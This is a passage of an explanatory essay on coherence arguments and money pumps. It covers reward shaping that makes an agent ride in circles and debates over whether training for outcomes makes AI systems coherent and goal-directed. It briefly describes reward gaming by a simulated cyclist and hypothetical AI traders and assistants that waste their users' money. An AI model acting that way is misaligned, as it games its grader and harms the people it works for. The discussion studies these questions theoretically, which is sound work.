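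With the first traveller's numbers and a discount factor of 0.9, staying in San Jose forever earns 4 points a step and is worth 40 in total. Circling from there earns 2, 0 and 3 points on each lap and is worth about 16.

Even a single lap can't be part of an optimal plan. After one lap the agent is back in the same state with the same future ahead of it. If the first lap was part of an optimal plan, a second would be just as good, and so would every lap after that. Circling forever would then be optimal, which we have just ruled out.

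If moving is free, circling does as well as staying only when every state on the loop is equally good, because each step spent in a state worse than b is a loss. In the case of the three rooms, only the last room counted, so an agent could go round for free without losing anything.

### When staying is not an option

A bicycle has to keep moving to stay upright, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Suppose Randløv and Alstrøm had rewarded their cyclist at every moment for being near the goal. If the ride didn't end on arrival, the best plan might be to circle the goal as tightly as possible. If arriving ended the ride and earned only a small reward, the best plan might be to circle just outside the goal.

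The commuter can't stay put either. His state includes the day of the week, so it changes even while he waits in San Jose.

Waiting can also be possible but carry a penalty. If the first traveller lost 3 points for each step it waited in any city, waiting in San Jose would earn 1 point per step, while going round would earn 5 points per lap, or about 1.7 per step. The proof requires the penalty for staying to be smaller than the penalty for moving, which may not be true for a traveller who has to pay for a hotel room.

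The proof also fails if moves earn rewards, as they did for the cyclist and for the passenger who likes riding in taxis. Putting the last move into the state doesn't rescue it. A reward for riding from San Jose to Berkeley then becomes a reward for being "in Berkeley, just arrived from San Jose", but the passenger can't stay in that state. After one step of waiting, she is in Berkeley and has not just arrived from anywhere, so she still has to keep moving to collect rewards.

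Finally, the proof assumes that the discount factor is the same whatever the agent does. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) questions whether rational preferences always fit a fixed discount factor. In its example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down but not climb up. The paper gives these paths utilities of 100, 0 and 50, and also assigns utilities to some routes that switch between them. No reward function with three states and a fixed discount factor can produce all these utilities, even though they look reasonable. The paper uses seven axioms to derive a more general sum in which the discount can depend on the current state and action.

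That generalisation can make a loop the best choice. The discount factor can be read as the chance of surviving to collect the next reward. Suppose an animal has a 90% chance of surviving each step if it keeps moving, but only a 50% chance if it stays where it is, because predators learn where to find it. With the traveller's rewards, staying in the best place is now worth 8 points instead of 40, while circling is still worth about 16. The animal should keep moving, even though its rewards depend only on where it is.

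### Four scores for the same lap

Suppose the three markers are worth 0, 10 and 20 points, with the one nearest the goal worth most. A cyclist starts at the nearest marker, goes out to the farthest, and comes back past the middle one. We can compare this lap with waiting at the nearest marker for three steps, without discounting:

| How the points count | Waiting | Lap with free moves | Lap at 1 point per move |
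|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the value of the final marker | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Value of the marker reached at each step | 60 | 30 | 27 |
| Change in value on each move | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Increases in value only | 0 | 20 | 17 |

All four scores use the same values for the same markers, and someone could loosely call any of them a "state-based utility". But a free lap is harmless in the first and third rows, wasteful in the second, and worth making in the fourth. Charging for moves makes the lap a mistake in the first three rows, but not in the fourth. And if the cyclist can't stand still, the 27 points in the second row may be the best it can get. To judge the lap, we have to know which places the cyclist prefers, how the values turn into a score, and whether it could have stood still.

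## An AI trading apples, bananas and cherries: does training for outcomes rule out loops?

The cyclist rode in circles because circling raised its score. If Randløv and Alstrøm had scored only where it was at the end of the ride, circling would have added nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about training in a comment on Rohin Shah's 2018 post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, in which Shah argued that any behaviour fits some utility function over histories.

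Yudkowsky's comment, written years after the post, describes someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each by enough to pay a penny. They swap an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, and end up three cents poorer. This has the same structure as the pizza order, but Yudkowsky also argues that almost any training that grades an AI system on later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles. The same goes for living things, which Yudkowsky thinks is why they mostly behave as if they rank what they want. An AI system could in principle have a preference over histories that makes it value going round the circle of trades, but that possibility gives us no reason to expect such a preference after training of this kind.

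### What the grade counts

Suppose an AI system starts each training run with an apple and 10 cents. At the end, it gets 5 points for any piece of fruit it holds and 1 point for each cent. The first two columns below use this scoring; swaps cost a cent each in the first and are free in the second. In the last column, swaps cost a cent again, but the grader also adds 2 points per swap, as an employer might pay a broker commission.

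| What the AI does | Final holdings, paid swaps | Final holdings, free swaps | Final holdings plus commission, paid swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| One circle | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Three circles | 6 | 15 | 24 |

Yudkowsky's argument fits the first column, where each circle loses the AI 3 points, whatever the fruit is worth. With free swaps, going round doesn't change the grade, so training neither encourages nor discourages it, as with the three rooms. With the commission, training should encourage circles, as it did for the bicycle. So it matters a great deal that the training grades only outcomes and doesn't reward anything along the way.

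The grade measures loss by the trainer's standard, whereas the money pumps in earlier examples measured it by the agent's own. One of Shah's examples, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", shows the difference. If its options are "accept" and "refuse", it will accept every swap and go round until its money runs out. Shah doubts that it makes sense to call this exploitation, because the agent doesn't seem to have any preferences. A trainer who grades final holdings would give it the same marks as an agent that goes round because of a preference cycle, or because it loves going round.

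This is a strength of Yudkowsky's argument, since the trainer can discourage the AI from going in circles without knowing why it does so. It also means that we can't tell from low marks for a circle which of these agents received them.

### The missing premise

Steven Byrnes replied that the argument needs two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that we still have to supply. The second is about what a very capable agent will do if it cares about outcomes. Byrnes reads Shah as saying only that the first part can't be left out. For example, an agent might want to avoid all planning and act at random, and being extremely good at this wouldn't make it pursue any outcome.

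Byrnes accepts that training is one way to get an agent that steers towards outcomes. Developers already reward AI systems for results that a computer can check, and he agrees that this favours systems that are good at bringing about results. But he regards the argument from training as a prediction about developers, and he thinks the term "coherence arguments" should apply only to what follows once an agent is steering towards outcomes. Another commenter objected that people use the term for a much wider range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's, and that defining it narrowly makes coherence arguments too easy to refute.

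The choice of standard matters more than the dispute over the word "coherent". If a coherent agent is one that does well by its own preferences, an AI that likes trading fruit in a circle can be coherent. If we instead count one result as better than another only when it leads to a better future outcome, the circle is a mistake, but we have put most of that conclusion into the definition. Byrnes calls this partly trivial and circular, which seems right.

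In 2019, a commenter tried to repair Yudkowsky's argument by changing what counts as an outcome. Two histories would count as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents, such as training or natural selection, is likely to favour one over the other. One AI might have an apple and 7 cents after trading fruit in a circle, while another has the same after dropping 3 cents down a drain. If no trainer cares how the money was lost, these would be the same outcome, and no utility function over outcomes could favour the circle for its own sake.

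This resembles Broome's rule, which treats two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. The 2019 version relies on a fact about trainers instead of a judgment about rationality, and the fact is easier to investigate. It also deals with the twitching robot, because nobody training a robot would probably care which exact sequence of twitches it made.

But a difference that trainers ignore may still matter to the AI. If nobody cares whether it makes a free circle of trades, nothing in its training discourages it from wanting to. Someone also replied to the commenter that coherence arguments don't help much once an argument depends on which goals we expect an AI to have. That may slightly understate their usefulness, since a trainer who cares about final holdings can use them to identify which patterns of trading will waste money.

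### A classroom stock market

Byrnes illustrates the missing premise with a class of teenagers who run a play stock market. They all want the prices on the board to be numbers they find funny, such as 67, 69 and 666, and none of them cares about finishing the lesson with lots of fake money. As a result, the market is full of opportunities for *arbitrage*, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive for a sure profit.

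Suppose the class trades the same share for play money at two desks. A group by the window sells to anyone at $67, and a group by the door buys from anyone at $69. Anyone could make $2 a share by buying at the window and selling at the door. But if nobody wants play money, nobody has a reason to do this, and the price gap remains.

Another commenter answered that pupils like these would quickly run out of money, leaving the market to people who trade consistently. If the group by the door starts with $6,900, it can buy 100 shares at $69, after which it can no longer hold up the price. A pupil who carries those shares across the room to the group makes $200. According to the commenter, this can happen even if nobody in the market cares about being coherent, because random variation in how people trade is enough. For example, the pupil with the shares might just like walking towards the door.

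The reply is right about markets in which people need money to keep trading. But if the teacher gave everyone a fresh $6,900 each morning, the joke could go on all term. Even without that, the group by the door got what it wanted for as long as it could afford it, like the customer who paid for the waiter's trips. Running out of money would force these pupils out of the market, but it wouldn't show that they had made a mistake by their own standards.

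Competition might not push out an AI that spends very little on trading in circles. An AI trader that makes $1 million a day and spends $3 of it trading fruits in a circle gives up 0.0003% of its profit. A slightly better trading strategy would easily make up for that, so competition would take a long time to remove the circular trading, if it ever did.

Byrnes takes the example to show how much depends on what the participants want. We can usually assume that people in a stock market want money. But the main dispute about very advanced AI systems is whether they will care almost exclusively about outcomes, so an argument about such systems can't assume the answer.

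### Paris and the gym

Katja Grace had challenged Shah on different grounds in a 2021 essay for AI Impacts. She argues that coherence depends on how behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs that someone actually has, so being able to explain a trip doesn't make the traveller coherent. She agrees that an airline would be silly to boast of money-pumping someone who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home, since the traveller may just have wanted a few days in Paris. But a different traveller could buy the same two tickets because of a real conflict in what she wants.

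Her AI example is an assistant that arranges a gym membership for its user:

| Deal | Price per week | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a membership | $5 | The gym |
| Accepts an upgrade | $7 | The gym and morning classes |
| Takes an off-peak discount | $6 | The gym in the evenings only |

The user ends up paying a dollar more than the original price for a gym they can no longer use in the mornings. An observer could excuse this by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to things, enjoys talking to the gym's sales bot, or wanted exactly this series of deals.

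Grace instead supposes that the assistant wants its user to have a gym membership, preferably a better one, and more money, but weighs these inconsistently. When it accepts the upgrade, it treats morning classes as worth at least $2 a week. When it takes the discount, it gives up the classes and morning use of the gym for $1. If it cares only about the membership and the money, and morning access is never a nuisance, no fixed set of weights can justify both decisions. It has wasted its user's money by its own standards, even though we could invent others by which it did well.

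This assumes that preferences are more than a summary of behaviour. To make the idea plausible, Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will give in. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over. Similarly, if an AI system's internal mechanisms conflict, we have reason to expect its behaviour to change, even if it now acts exactly like a system without the conflict.

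If we looked inside the fruit trader and found that it preferred apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and disliked losing money, then trading in a circle would be a mistake, even if we could easily excuse the behaviour from outside. But the trader would have no preferences to violate if all we found was a rule to choose the action that starts with "A". Grace acknowledges that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to such a system, though its makers might still want to stop it from wasting money.

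### Who has a reason to stop the loop

The AI Impacts essay describes three ways incoherence could create pressure for change. The agent may reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may make it more coherent, or it may lose out to coherent competitors. Omohundro's self-improving system is an example of the first. Yudkowsky's comment concerns the second, and the reply about the classroom concerns the third.

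An AI with a preference cycle could face all three kinds of pressure. An AI that loves going round has no reason of its own to stop, because it already gets what it pays for, but a trainer or a competitor may still stop it. In a footnote, Grace describes an AI that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you could have done better together, so you have a reason to change the AI even though its preferences are consistent.

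So if a system stops going in circles after training, we can't infer that it used to have a preference cycle, because its trainer may have removed a taste that was consistent but expensive.

Grace also thinks that Shah's argument is too concerned with what is logically possible. Coherence can make a behaviour less likely without ruling it out. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones. If it becomes more consistent, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start valuing some exact sequence of red and blue balls. By the same reasoning, a fruit trader that wants to get rid of its cycle is more likely to reverse one of its three preferences than to start valuing the cycle itself. Either change would remove the conflict, but reversing one preference leaves the trader wanting much the same things as before.

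Grace concedes in another footnote that it is less clear why the trader should want to change at all. The trader would rather have an apple and 10 cents than an apple and 7 cents, so it can count the circle as a loss. But it also preferred the result of each swap to what it had before, so it can count the circle as three improvements. Its preferences support both descriptions, so something else has to determine which preference gives way. Grace suspects that in practice creatures like this often do want to reform, and that how they do so depends on their design.

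She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still make choices that no utility function for money can explain. A summary page that AI Impacts published two weeks after her essay concludes only that advanced AI faces some pressure to become more coherent. It adds that a system arguably also faces pressure to become more goal-directed if it is already at least slightly goal-directed.

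### What Yudkowsky was assuming

In 2025, before replying to the fruit comment, Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky and some others seemed to expect superintelligent AI systems to behave, at least as a strong default, as if they cared only about future states. A commenter on that post accused Byrnes of attributing to Yudkowsky a claim Yudkowsky had never made. The commenter argued that people spend money on theme parks and nobody claims this is irrational.

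Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* discusses whether people could see an AI system acting against its own goals. Byrnes argued that an observer who allows every possible utility function can never see this, so either Yudkowsky was assuming an unstated restriction on what the AI wants, or the essay was full of errors.

The commenter replied by going through the essay's examples. In the hospital example, Yudkowsky specifies that the administrator cares only about how many lives he saves. In another, he says that logic can't prove that all apples have the same utility, because you may prefer some apples to others. The argument starts once you have said what you prefer. The commenter conceded that the pizza example doesn't spell out what the customer cares about, but thought it was obvious.

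Someone who pays extra for certainty might defend a choice that looks inconsistent by saying that she values the comfortable feeling of being certain while she decides. Yudkowsky accepts that nothing is mathematically wrong with this. He objects that she must then care more about the feeling than about what she is deciding, which is believable if she is buying a stuffed animal but less so if millions of dollars or people's lives are at stake.

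A feeling during a decision is part of a history, so this is good evidence that Yudkowsky didn't mean to exclude preferences over histories. It also suggests judging the fruit trader by how much it spends on going round. We could easily believe that an AI likes going round enough to spend three cents on it. If it spent a hospital's whole budget, we would want better evidence for the same explanation, because the AI would have to care more about going round than about the patients.

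Byrnes still had some reason to complain, because readers have to supply the assumption that the pizza customer and the taxi passenger don't enjoy going round in circles. Even the commenter had thought for a year or two that Yudkowsky's essays were meant to prove more than they do. Byrnes remained unconvinced about what Yudkowsky believed, but he added a caveat to his post and stopped making the claim.

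A second commenter went further, saying that they and Yudkowsky both expect smart AI systems to have utilities over whole histories of the world. On this view, a utility function can favour going round in circles. Someone who proposes a preference over histories should still write it down, because it may be so complicated that an AI is unlikely to learn it. Byrnes agreed that he hadn't done this for the preferences he had in mind. It would be easy for the fruit circle, since "five points for each completed circle, less one for each cent" is a very simple goal. Byrnes is interested in the preference that people remain in control throughout, which is much harder to write down.

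### Coherent about something in particular

John Wentworth had a similar discussion in 2025 about his theorem on utility over the final state. He said that coherence is about whether a system fits a utility function over some specific kind of thing, rather than over anything at all.

Whether the fruit trader is coherent therefore depends on what its utility function is defined over. If it starts with an apple and 10 cents and goes round once, its behaviour doesn't fit any utility function over final fruit and cash that increases with cash. The same behaviour may fit a utility function over completed circles. Even if it does, the first finding is useful because it shows that the trader isn't choosing its swaps only for what it will have at the end.

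Wentworth also repeated his view that a system that is incoherent in this sense must be working mainly towards short-range goals. This fits a trader that wants each new fruit as soon as it sees it. It fits less well with a trader that saves for months, turns down hundreds of tempting swaps, and then spends everything on one long cycle of trades through every fruit in the market. That trader would end up with an apple and no money, as a short-sighted one might, but it would have been working towards a distant goal all along.
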